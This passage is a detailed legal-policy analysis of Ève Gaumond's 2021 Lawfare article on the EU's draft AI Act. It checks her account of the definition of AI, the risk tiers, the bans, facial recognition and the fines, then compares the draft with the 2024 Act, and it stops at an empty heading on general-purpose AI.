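# Ève Gaumond's 2021 Lawfare article on the European Union's proposed AI Act

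## The article and the proposal it set out to explain

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. It bans a few uses of the technology, puts heavy duties on some others and leaves most alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the first draft on 21 April 2021 as *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021). On 4 June, Lawfare, an American website about law and national security, published Ève Gaumond's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), which explained the draft to North American readers.

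Gaumond was a graduate student at Laval University in Quebec and an affiliate of the province's Observatory on the Societal Impact of AI and Digital Technologies. She researched the use of AI to improve access to judicial information. Her article focused on the provisions she thought most likely to shape the debate about regulating AI "on this side of the Atlantic". She warned that Americans, used to a hands-off approach to technology, might see the European framework as an obstacle to innovation, but she still wanted the United States to help shape the framework.

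Before Gaumond's article appeared, Mark MacCarthy and Kenneth Propp had described the draft in a Lawfare post, which the Brookings Institution reprinted as *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules*. They found gaps in the draft but called it "a comprehensive and thoughtful start". Gaumond quoted that phrase in her first paragraph, then said she would build on their discussion. She opened with the draft's history and its definition of AI, to which they had given only a sentence or two each. A search by title found no reviews of her article, replies to it or citations of it, so there is no basis for crediting it with any influence.

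The proposal Gaumond was explaining had no legal force yet. In the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission proposes a law, and then the European Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend it until they agree on one version. Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council", according to the European Parliament's summary of the draft, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Once adopted, a regulation applies directly in every member state. Gaumond told her readers to expect significant amendments. She wrote that the Commission, Parliament and Council all had to agree on the final text, which fairly describes the negotiations, though only Parliament and the Council adopt the law. Kirch, Pearce and Dayanim (2021) made that division clear in *The EU's First Mover Advantage as it Proposes a New Regulatory "System"*, a law firm's note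 to clients, and counted 85 articles and nine annexes in the proposal.

### From ethics guidelines to a draft law

Gaumond began her history in 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The Commission had set up the group, 52 experts in all, the year before. Its members consulted the European AI Alliance, a forum of about 4,000 participants, and revised their text after more than 500 submissions. They arrived at seven requirements for an AI system that people could trust:

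- people keep control of the system and can oversee it
- it works reliably and safely
- it respects privacy, and its developers manage data properly
- its workings and limits are open to view
- it treats people fairly and does not discriminate
- it serves society and the environment
- someone answers for what it does

The guidelines were voluntary, but more than 350 organisations tested a checklist based on them, and the Commission used their feedback as part of its case for legislating. Existing law already reflected several of the guidelines' requirements, but in many sectors it had nothing specific on transparency, traceability or human oversight.

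The European Commission then published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020. A white paper is a policy document that invites comment before any law exists. The Commission announced that it was considering binding requirements, based partly on the ethics guidelines, for high-risk applications only. It took comments until 14 June on support for AI in the European economy, options for regulating AI, and safety and liability.

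Gaumond put the number of participants at 1,200. The explanatory memorandum, the Commission's introduction to the draft, gives the exact figure as 1,215: 406 individuals, 352 companies and business associations, 160 civil society organisations, 152 academic and research institutions, 73 public authorities and 72 others. She wrote, correctly, that people "from a variety of perspectives" had made their voices heard, but she said little about how far they disagreed. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) reports views on the central question, whether to confine new obligations to high-risk applications. Of those who responded, 42.5% were in favour and 30.6% had doubts. Small and medium-sized firms backed the limit by 51% to 21%, while more civil society organisations opposed it than supported it.

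She then wrote that the comments led the Commission to "abandon the contemplated sectoral approach" in favour of a wider and simpler one, under which all high-risk applications would carry heightened obligations wherever they occurred. Checking this claim means establishing whether the approach changed and, if so, whether the consultation caused the change.

The European Commission changed its test for high-risk AI between the white paper and the draft Act. Under the white paper, an application would count as high-risk if it both belonged to a sector on a fixed list (such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector) and was likely to create significant risks in its particular use. A hospital's appointment scheduler would meet the first condition but not the second, because a fault in it would not normally endanger anyone enough to justify a law. In the draft, the Commission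 dropped the sector condition, and a stand-alone system would count as high-risk if its intended use appeared on a list of specific uses.

"Abandon" overstates the change, however. The white paper already envisaged one law for the whole economy, with the sector serving as a filter. Applications affecting recruitment and workers' rights bypassed that filter, as did remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. When the Commission later compared its policy options, it used "sectoral" differently, to mean a set of separate measures for separate problems, with each field's own authorities in charge. It rejected that option too, but had not proposed it in the white paper.

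The memorandum gives little support to Gaumond's account of the cause, and its summary of the consultation, if anything, points the other way. The European Commission reported there that most respondents favoured a risk-based approach, and that the types of risk should be based on "a sector-by-sector and case-by-case approach".

Some respondents did object to the two-part test. The outside study that the Commission had ordered for its impact assessment, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, analyzes 408 position papers from the consultation. At least 19 called the test inadequate, and at least five, all from business associations and large companies, argued against classifying risk by sector. Two of the three smaller firms that raised the matter wanted to keep the sectors. These counts are minimums, since the analysts recorded no more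 than three main arguments from each paper, but they are small compared with the at least 74 papers that said the definition of "high-risk" was unclear or needed work.

The Commission gave its own reason in a footnote to the impact assessment. It wrote that broad sectors "are not really helpful" for finding specific high-risk uses, because a risky sector contains harmless applications (such as document management in the courts) and a safe sector may contain dangerous ones. It kept this position although the European Parliament had proposed combining sectors with uses. The consultation was one of several sources of candidate uses that officials screened for the new list. Gaumond was therefore right about the direction of the change and may have been partly right about its cause, but the Commission's stated reason was practical, and the memorandum does not attribute the decision to the respondents.

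The position papers more likely influenced the number of risk levels. The white paper divided applications into high-risk and everything else. Many respondents found this too crude, and at least six papers recommended the five-level scheme of Germany's Data Ethics Commission. Gaumond's remark that Germany first proposed a tiered approach in Europe refers to that commission's work. She counted four levels in the draft. The similarity suggests that the papers contributed to the change, but does not prove it.

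Her phrase "wherever they may occur" is also too broad. She mentioned two exceptions, military use and "certain uses" by eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border and police databases. She attributed the first to jurisdiction, and the Commission likewise pointed to the separate part of the EU treaties that governs foreign and security policy. The second was mainly about timing. It exempted AI components already in service, or put into service within a year of the law's start date, unless their design or purpose later changed significantly. She left out a bigger exception for AI in products under older safety legislation, such as cars and aircraft. The draft would not apply directly to such AI, but lawmakers would have to take its requirements into account when writing the rules for those products. Much of the sectoral approach therefore survived for transport.

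Gaumond also did not mention that the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews the quality of impact assessments, initially gave the proposal's assessment a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020. Officials revised it substantially, and the board approved it on 21 March 2021, a month before publication.

### What counted as an AI system

Any law on AI has to settle which software it covers. The Commission did so in two steps, a method Gaumond called hybrid. Article 3 of the draft defined an AI system as software that meets two conditions. Its developers must have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I, and it must be able, for objectives that humans set, to produce results that affect its surroundings, for instance forecasts, suggestions, decisions or new content. The list had three entries:

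- machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data, including deep learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems that apply rules written by people
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

Gaumond reproduced both parts accurately; the Center for Data Innovation's *More Than Meets the AI* (2021) has the same wording. She called the general definition expansive and somewhat vague, and traced it to the one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, had adopted in 2019. The debt is plain. The differences matter too, and she did not go into them. The OECD had added that AI systems operate "with varying levels of autonomy". The Commission left autonomy out, which removed one possible way of telling AI from ordinary software, and relied on the list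 of techniques for legal certainty. It also wanted the power to update the list as the technology changed. (The 2024 Act does without the list.)

The Commission deliberately chose a broad definition, but not as broad a scope as Parliament wanted. Parliament had asked for the law to cover "related technologies" too, including any able to detect biometric, genetic "or other data", and the Commission rejected this as excessively broad. Yet most of those who raised the subject in the consultation had asked for a narrow, clear and precise definition. At least 37 position papers described the expert group's earlier definition as too broad, and 27 described it as too narrow. Businesses mostly considered it too broad, while academics and non-governmental organisations mostly considered it too narrow.

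The third entry on the list drew ridicule after the draft was published. Gaumond quoted the charge that the EU was "proposing to regulate the use of Bayesian estimation", without naming who had made it. Christofides made the same complaint in *The EU wants to regulate statistics*. Legal scholars Ebers, Hoch and colleagues, writing for the Robotics & AI Law Society in 2021, objected more soberly that the definition covered almost every computer program.

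Bayesian estimation is a method of revising a probability as evidence comes in. It rests on Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Suppose that 40% of incoming mail is spam, and that the word "lottery" occurs in 10% of spam messages and 0.5% of genuine ones. The probability that a message with that word is spam is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.003), or about 93%. A hospital could use the same arithmetic with symptoms in place of words and illnesses in place of spam. The idea of regulating such a calculation understandably sounded absurd.

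Gaumond granted that the critics had a point, since a broad definition leaves developers unsure of their legal position. But she argued that the definition only determines which systems the law can cover, while the obligations depend on what a system is for. For example, a spam filter built on Bayesian statistics would face no new legal requirements, but a Bayesian network (a model that links many probabilities together) that ranks emergency room patients by urgency "likely would".

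Gaumond's spam filter example is sound, as Parliament's summary of the draft also lists spam filters among the applications that anyone could keep using freely. Her triage tool example is less straightforward, and she did not explain her reasoning. The draft's list of high-risk uses included dispatching emergency services, but that is a different task from ranking patients who have already arrived. Product law provides a stronger basis for her classification. Software that its maker intends for medical purposes counts as a medical device in the EU, and the draft treated AI in such products as high-risk if the device already needed an outside assessment. Whether a given triage tool needed one would depend on the device rules, so Gaumond was right to say "likely".

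This answers the charge she quoted. The Commission proposed to regulate certain uses of software, and Bayesian estimation was covered only as one way of building that software. It also made sense to include older methods because, as MacCarthy and Propp pointed out, traditional statistical techniques had long been used to build models for credit scoring and for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. A law confined to machine learning would have protected applicants wrongly refused a loan because of a neural network but not those wrongly refused because of a simple formula, even though the harm is the same.

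The reply is weaker against the more careful objection. A developer of simple statistical software for a listed use, such as a scoring sheet that ranks job applicants, would face the same requirements as the developer of a deep-learning system for that use, even if anyone could check the scoring sheet by hand. And a system with no duties under the 2021 proposal might acquire some later, because the Commission could add new uses to the high-risk list within the areas already on it. Gaumond noted that power later in her article but did not connect it to the worry about uncertainty.

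## What the article said the draft would ban and require

Gaumond called the gradation of risks the core idea of the proposal. She presented it as a pyramid, with minimal risk at the base, followed by limited, high and unacceptable risk. The introduction to the European Commission's draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), has only three levels because it combines low and minimal risk. Four is still a reasonable count, since a few uses carried their own disclosure duties. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) also sorted the rules into four groups.

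### Minimal and limited risk

The base of the pyramid held every system the Commission had not singled out. Gaumond's examples were spam filters and AI-enabled video games, and she quoted the Commission's view that "the vast majority" of AI systems in the EU belonged there. These systems would face no new legal requirements, but under Article 69 the Commission and the member states would encourage voluntary codes of conduct. Gaumond thought these codes might still shape how companies built the systems.

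Article 52 set disclosure duties for limited-risk systems. Providers, who develop a system and offer it under their own name, had to design chatbots and voice assistants so that people knew they were dealing with a machine. Deployers, the organisations and professionals that use a system (the draft and Gaumond both say "users"), had to label deep fakes and tell people when software was reading their emotions or categorising them by their bodily features. Gaumond rightly called this category porous, because the same duties could also apply to a high-risk system.

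Gaumond was inconsistent about uses of limited or no risk. In her overview, she wrote that the draft "says nothing" about them, apart from encouraging codes of conduct. But a few paragraphs later, she correctly set out the binding duties of Article 52.

Gaumond also wrote that Article 52 gave people in the EU "the right to know" that a video was fake or that they were talking to a chatbot. The Commission had drafted duties for companies and public bodies, but no article entitled individuals to the information or gave them a procedure for complaining if they didn't receive it. Someone fooled by a chatbot would therefore have depended on a national authority to act. She noted that emotion recognition, unlike the other uses, had no exemption for crime-fighting. She did not mention that providers were exempt from disclosing a chatbot if its nature was obvious, or that deployers were exempt from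 labeling a deep fake if freedom of expression or of the arts required it.

MacCarthy and Propp pointed to a larger gap, which was that the draft would not have required anyone to tell people that an algorithm had sorted them for public benefits, credit, education or a job. Gaumond did not mention this, and her phrase "the right to know" makes it easy to miss. In her example of emergency room triage, software might move a patient down the queue based on symptoms a nurse entered. The draft would not have required the hospital to tell the patient, although data protection law might have.

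Gaumond reported that many observers thought the science behind emotion recognition was flawed and that requiring disclosure was not enough. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius agreed, citing a literature review which found that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. They feared that a disclosure rule would lend the practice legitimacy, and doubted that it would add anything to data protection law, which already requires organisations to tell people how they process personal data.

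### Two ways into the high-risk category

The draft would classify an AI system as high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that needed an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. Gaumond's examples were machinery, medical devices and toys. She mentioned only safety components, although her triage tool would more likely be a product in its own right.

Gaumond simplified most in explaining how the rules would apply to these products. She wrote that lawmakers would add the new obligations to the sectoral laws, so that complying with those laws would mean complying with the AI Act. For her three examples, the draft's requirements would have applied directly, and whoever assessed the product under existing law would have checked them at the same time. The European Commission planned to amend other laws only for cars, aircraft and similar products, which the draft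 did not cover directly. Gaumond treated the two arrangements as one, but she was right about the practical result for a toy manufacturer, which would have needed only a single assessment.

A stand-alone system could be high-risk because of its use. Gaumond reproduced the eight areas correctly, though only particular uses within each area counted.

| Area | Examples of high-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Biometric identification and categorisation | recognising people at a distance by their faces |
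| Critical infrastructure | safety components for road traffic and for water, gas, heating and electricity supply |
| Education and training | deciding admissions, marking tests |
| Employment | recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers |
| Essential services and benefits | scoring credit, deciding on public benefits, dispatching emergency services |
| Law enforcement | predicting offences, judging the reliability of evidence |
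| Migration, asylum and borders | examining visa and asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | helping judges to research and apply the law |

Software that only anonymises court decisions, for instance, was not high-risk. Gaumond wrote that the Commission could amend the list of high-risk areas, but Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that it could add uses only within the eight existing areas. Parliament or the Council could veto any addition.

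Every high-risk system had to meet what Gaumond counted as five requirements:

- Providers train and test the system on relevant, representative, error-free and complete data, and look for biases and gaps.
- They tell deployers what the system is for, what it can do and where it fails.
- They design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stop it.
- They make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.
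- They document how they built it, and the system automatically logs events while it runs.

Gaumond's list is accurate but incomplete. The draft's first requirement was a risk management system, under which the provider had to identify foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, and keep reducing them for as long as the AI system was in use. Gaumond mentioned this only as one of the things to document.

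Gaumond repeated the strict wording of Article 10 on data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted that a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, softened this wording so that data had only to be "sufficiently" free of errors and complete for the purpose. Gaumond's description of oversight was more lenient than the draft. She wrote that overseers should grasp a system's main limitations but need not know precisely how it reaches a decision, whereas Article 14 required them to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations, as appropriate to the circumstances.

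The draft's oversight requirements were also weaker than her summary suggests. Providers had to make oversight possible, but deployers only had to follow the provider's instructions. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared the published draft with a version leaked in January 2021, which required deployers to let overseers reject a system's output without fear of negative consequences. The Commission replaced that requirement with a provision letting deployers decide how to use their own resources.

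### The triage tool from documentation to monitoring

Gaumond did not take her triage tool through the procedure, but it is a useful test of her description. Suppose that the tool counts as a medical device and that device law already requires an outside assessment. Under the draft, the process would run as follows:

1. The provider writes technical documentation covering the tool's design, training data, test results and risks. A single file serves both the device rules and the AI requirements.
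2. The tool undergoes a conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes before sale whether it meets the requirements. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to do such work, checks the AI requirements as part of its assessment of the device.
3. The provider draws up one declaration of conformity for both laws. In doing so it takes responsibility for compliance, and it keeps the declaration available to the authorities for ten years.
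4. The provider adds the CE marking, the logo that shows a product meets EU requirements, followed by the notified body's number. With software, the marking can go on the accompanying documents.
5. After the sale, the provider collects data on how the tool performs in hospitals. The hospitals monitor it too, and stop using it if it appears to put patients at risk. A substantial change to the tool means a new assessment, unless the provider had planned the change and the original assessment covered it.

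Gaumond outlined the same sequence. She wrote that providers could show compliance through self-assessment, with remote biometric identification as the only exception. That was true of stand-alone systems, but the triage tool in her own example would still have needed assessment by a notified body if it counted as high-risk because it was a medical device.

She gave no figures for the cost of these requirements. The European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these would add roughly 5% to 9% of the price. Deployers would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

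### Who checks the provider

Providers of most stand-alone systems would have carried out their own conformity assessment, called internal control, with no outside examination before the system went on sale. The provider of software that ranks job applicants, for example, would check its own quality management, documentation and monitoring plan against the requirements, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking. The Commission argued that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop, and it kept the power to require outside assessment for more systems later.

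Gaumond reported this arrangement without criticising it, but MacCarthy and Propp considered it one of the draft's main weaknesses. They wrote that the assessment was a procedure that would produce no audit report for the public or a regulator to read. The public would see a mark, but the declaration behind it could stay private.

MacCarthy and Propp's objection is stronger for the public than for regulators, who could demand the technical documentation, the training data and, where necessary, the source code. They acknowledged those powers elsewhere in their post. Neither they nor Gaumond mentioned the public database in which providers would have had to register stand-alone high-risk systems and give information about each system and its assessment. Outsiders could have examined that information, but the database would not have given them an independent audit.

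The rule for remote biometric identification was stricter. A provider could choose internal control only if it had fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needed a notified body. If the buyer was a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisory authority would replace the notified body. Gaumond left out the option of following standards when she first mentioned the rule, but included it in her section on facial recognition. MacCarthy and Propp did not mention that option.

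Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius observed that the Commission hoped to have standards ready before the law applied. If it succeeded, providers of stand-alone systems, even biometric ones, might never need a notified body.

They were also uneasy about who would write the standards. The job would probably go to CEN and CENELEC, two private standardisation organisations that the draft did not name. Companies could in theory interpret the legal requirements for themselves, but following a standard is cheaper and safer, so Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the "real rule-making" to happen in standard-setting. Consumer groups struggle to afford to take part in that work, and Parliament has no binding veto over the results. Choosing an acceptable error rate involves a value judgement even for a toy, and a much more serious one for software that screens asylum seekers. Gaumond mentioned the standards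 only once and did not discuss who would write them.

### The four bans

Article 5 banned four practices:

- using subliminal techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group due to age or disability, with the same likely result
- social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf
- police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places

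Gaumond illustrated the ban on subliminal techniques with an inaudible sound that keeps a truck driver at the wheel longer than is safe. She illustrated the ban on exploiting vulnerable groups with a talking doll that urges a child towards dangerous behaviour. Both examples came from Commission briefings, and Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought they "border on the fantastical".

Gaumond stated the condition of harm but did not ask how much it would exclude. She described the ban on subliminal techniques as covering some "dark-patterned" systems. Dark patterns are usually design tricks, such as those that get people to give a website more personal data than it needs, and few are subliminal or cause the sort of harm the ban required. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius added that harm often accumulates without any single event serious enough to prove, that few sellers would admit they intended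 to manipulate people, and that EU consumer law already covered much of the same ground. They expected the two bans to have little practical effect. MacCarthy and Propp were less critical and wrote that the effect would depend on what regulators decided to call manipulative.

Gaumond was more sceptical about social scoring. She thought the ban was aimed at China, whose social credit system Western countries had described incorrectly, and called its purpose symbolic. MacCarthy and Propp likewise called it "a matter of optics". Gaumond overstated the ban's reach when she wrote that public authorities could not use AI to assess people's trustworthiness. The draft banned this only if the score led to bad treatment that was disproportionate or that arose in a context unrelated to the data. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found it hard to tell which contexts were related, since credit card records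 and welfare payments might or might not share one. They also asked why private companies were exempt, when losing access to delivery or telecommunications services can do as much harm as losing a public service.

### The facial recognition compromise

The ban on police use was the most contested of the four, and Gaumond gave it a section of its own. While preparing its 2020 white paper, the Commission had considered a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public places, then dropped the idea and asked for a debate. France, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark replied that public security might justify the technology under strict conditions. Members of the public who answered the online survey mainly wanted a ban. (Denmark had less at stake than the others, because its opt-out from EU police and justice rules meant that this ban would not have bound it.)

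Gaumond described the outcome as a compromise with two levels. All remote biometric identification would be high-risk and face the stricter assessment. On top of that, police could not use it in real time in publicly accessible places, except for three purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
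- finding, identifying or prosecuting suspects in any of 32 kinds of offence, taken from the EU law on arrest warrants

The police would need authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority before each use, although in an emergency they could apply during or after it.

Gaumond wrote that the exceptions covered "a rather broad range of situations". The 32 offences included terrorism, rape, human trafficking, computer-related crime and environmental crime. She did not mention that an offence also had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the member state concerned, so the same crime might qualify in one state but not in another. This condition narrowed the list only modestly, because it depended on the maximum sentence rather than the one a suspect was likely to receive.

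Her omission of national law is more serious. The exceptions were broad in what they permitted, as she argued, but they would not have applied automatically. Each member state would have had to pass detailed rules before its police could use any of them, and could have allowed all three purposes, some or none. The police would also have had to respect limits on time, place and the people they searched for.

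Other gaps in the ban, which Gaumond did not discuss, support her scepticism. The ban did not cover identifying people in recorded footage, so police could still have searched video of a protest the next day. MacCarthy and Propp recognised this, as did Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also pointed out that the ban did not stop European companies from selling real-time systems to governments abroad, and they found it unclear whether one authorisation might cover everyone on a list of wanted people.

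Gaumond correctly noted that the draft would let private companies use real-time identification if they met the high-risk requirements. But data protection law would usually require the consent of every person scanned, which Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered effectively impossible to obtain.

Gaumond concluded from the exceptions that the EU's claim to champion fundamental rights in AI had become "harder to sustain". She cited the policy analyst Daniel Leufer, who rejected the idea that only the EU was regulating risky AI, and pointed out that Portland, Boston and San Francisco had already banned facial recognition by city departments. The comparison undermines any European claim to be the only or strictest regulator, but it does not show that the draft would have weakened existing protection. EU data protection law already covered the field, and the draft added a ban and an authorisation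 procedure. Many critics nonetheless feared that the draft would legitimise mass surveillance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had already called for a moratorium when Gaumond wrote. Two weeks later, his office and the board of national data protection authorities jointly called for a general ban.

### Fines and enforcement

Gaumond wrote that engaging in a banned practice or breaking the data rules could bring a fine of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, and other violations up to €20 million or 4%. She omitted the lowest level of fines, up to €10 million or 2% for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies. She also omitted the words "whichever is higher", which matter more to the large American companies she had in mind. Above €500 million in turnover, 6% exceeds €30 million, so a company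 with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The figures might overstate the risk to those companies. MacCarthy and Propp thought Big Tech had emerged "virtually unscathed" because the high-risk list left out the algorithms behind social media, search, online shopping and app stores. Gaumond expected significant effects on American developers and did not address this argument.

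National authorities would have done most of the enforcing, under a division of powers that MacCarthy and Propp called "particularly baroque". Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius counted the enforcement regime among their most serious concerns. The size of the fines could mislead, because each member state could decide whether, and how far, to fine its own public authorities. Two of the four bans, on social scoring and on police facial recognition, were aimed mainly at such authorities, so in some countries a public body that broke them might have faced no fine. Gaumond did not mention this clause or the authorities that would enforce the law.

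## How the 2024 Act differed from the draft she described

Most of the structure Gaumond described remained after three years of negotiation. The final Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) still sorts AI by risk, from banned practices down to systems with no new duties, and Annex III still lists high-risk uses in the same eight areas. Providers of high-risk systems must still manage risks and data, keep documentation and logs, inform deployers, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the systems are accurate and secure. They also still add the CE marking and, in every listed area except biometrics, assess their own compliance through internal control.

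The European Parliament and the Council each rewrote the draft before negotiating with each other. The Council adopted its position unanimously on 6 December 2022. Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, and three-way talks with the Commission began the same day. The fifth and last round, from 6 to 8 December 2023, produced a political agreement. The Council's presidency (2024), the member state that chairs its meetings, then told national representatives what each side had won and conceded. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the compromise on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

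The Digital Omnibus on AI changed parts of the Act in 2026, but the text adopted in 2024 is the fairer comparison with the draft Gaumond read.

| Provision | Draft, 2021 | 2024 Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | software built with a listed technique | machine-based system that infers how to produce outputs |
| Banned practices | four | eight |
| Social scoring ban | public authorities | anyone |
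| Offences that justify live police identification of suspects | 32, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | 16, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Listed use that poses no significant risk | high-risk | exempt, on conditions |
| Training data | free of errors and complete | the same, "to the best extent possible" |
| Rights assessment by deployers | none | public bodies and some private ones |
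| General-purpose AI models | no specific rules | separate chapter |
| Top fine for a banned practice | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% |
| Top fine for breaking the data rules | €30 million or 6% | €15 million or 3% |

### A narrower definition and a shorter reach

The 2024 Act dropped the much-ridiculed list of techniques and defined an AI system without naming any. The Council had first tried to shorten the list. SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) described a definition limited to machine learning and to logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which left out the entry on statistics and Bayesian estimation. In the final definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, and operates "with varying levels of autonomy",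 the OECD phrase that the Commission had left out in 2021.

The presidency explained that the definition was not meant to cover simpler software that only carries out rules written by people. This partly answers the objection about uncertainty, in which Gaumond had seen some merit. A scoring sheet that gives job applicants points under a manager's own rules probably falls outside the law. But the law then doesn't protect an applicant whom the sheet wrongly rejects. The boundary is also still unclear, because "infers" is a less exact test than a list, and lawmakers had to ask the Commission for guidelines on it.

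Article 6(3) narrowed the law's reach in another way. In the draft, any system with a listed use was high-risk. Under the 2024 Act, a provider can conclude that its system poses no significant risk, provided that the system does one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
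- prepares the ground for an assessment

Software that files job applications by date of arrival would probably qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. A tool that scores candidates on their personal qualities remains high-risk, because software that profiles people never qualifies. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in the EU database. A national authority can overrule the provider and fine it for misclassifying a system to avoid the requirements.

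Annex III now names "emergency healthcare patient triage systems", so Gaumond's view that her example, a Bayesian network for triage, "likely would" face new obligations no longer depends on medical device law. The exemption would seldom help the provider of such a tool, since ranking patients by urgency directly influences the decision. Device law still determines whether a notified body or the provider checks the tool.

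The 2024 Act relaxed the rule on training data, which Gaumond had repeated in its strict form. By early 2022, Council negotiators had acknowledged that no data set can be completely free of errors. Article 10 now requires data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as error-free and complete as possible for the purpose. The Commission had put a similar qualification in a recital, and lawmakers moved the idea into the binding text.

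### Eight bans in place of four

Lawmakers kept the four original bans, with changes, and added four more:

- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to work out an individual's race, politics, union membership, religion or philosophy, sex life or sexual orientation

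The presidency described the compromise on biometric categorisation as "very limited" and the one on predictive policing as "limited and targeted". Police may still use software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts.

The 2024 Act bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and schools, while observers Gaumond had cited wanted a complete ban. Elsewhere the technology is high-risk, and deployers must generally tell people about it. The Act weakened one protection by allowing an exception to disclosure in criminal investigations where the law permits the use. Gaumond had noted that the draft allowed no such exception for emotion recognition.

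The ban on manipulation now covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" as well as subliminal ones. It also applies to any significant harm, including financial harm. Gaumond's phrase "dark-patterned" was too broad for the draft but fits the Act better, although the ban still excludes design tricks that cause only minor harm. Lawmakers also extended the protection of vulnerable groups to people in a difficult social or economic situation.

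The 2024 Act extended the social scoring ban to private companies, which the draft had exempted. The Council of the European Union had proposed this change in its first compromise text, in November 2021. The Act keeps the draft's conditions about unfair treatment, so an ordinary credit score is not automatically illegal. The wider ban is harder to dismiss as a symbolic gesture aimed at China, which was a reasonable reading of the draft.

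The Act widened one police exception and narrowed another. Police may use live identification to search for missing people generally, where the draft had mentioned missing children. For suspects, lawmakers halved the list of offences and raised the sentence threshold. Of the five offences Gaumond named as examples, they removed only computer-related crime, so her description of the exceptions as "rather broad" still holds for the kinds of crime they cover.

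The 2024 Act made the procedure considerably stricter. Police may use a live system only to confirm the identity of a specific person they are looking for. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system, although registration can wait in an emergency. In urgent cases they may start without authorisation, but they must apply for it within 24 hours, and if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. As in the draft, no exception applies until a member state passes a law allowing it.

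Lawmakers also addressed recorded footage, which the draft's ban had left out. Police who use facial recognition on recordings to search for a suspect need authorisation within 48 hours at the latest, except for a first identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. They may not search footage of a protest indiscriminately, without any link to a crime, a threat or a missing person.

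### What people must be told, and what a breach can cost

Under Article 26 of the 2024 Act, deployers must tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace. These duties largely close the disclosure gap that MacCarthy and Propp identified in 2021.

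Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. If a decision significantly affects someone and they consider the effect harmful to their health, safety or rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers all the listed areas except critical infrastructure, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can also complain to a national authority. Gaumond's reference to a "right to know" was premature, but the final law comes much closer to providing one than the draft did.

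The Act also gave deployers a larger role in oversight, requiring them to assign it to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital must therefore ensure that the nurse supervising the triage tool has all four, in addition to following the provider's instructions.

Fines moved in opposite directions. Take a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion that trains a high-risk system on data that do not meet the requirements. The maximum fine is the higher of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover:

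- draft: 6% × €2 billion = €120 million, which exceeds €30 million
- 2024 Act: 3% × €2 billion = €60 million, which exceeds €15 million

The maximum fine for breaking the data rules therefore fell by half, because lawmakers moved those rules out of the most serious category. For a banned practice, the same company's maximum rose from €120 million to €140 million. Small and medium-sized firms gained most, since their limit is now the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A small firm with a turnover of €10 million that broke the data rules could in theory have been fined €30 million under the draft, but at most €300,000 under the 2024 Act.

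### The chapter on general-purpose AI

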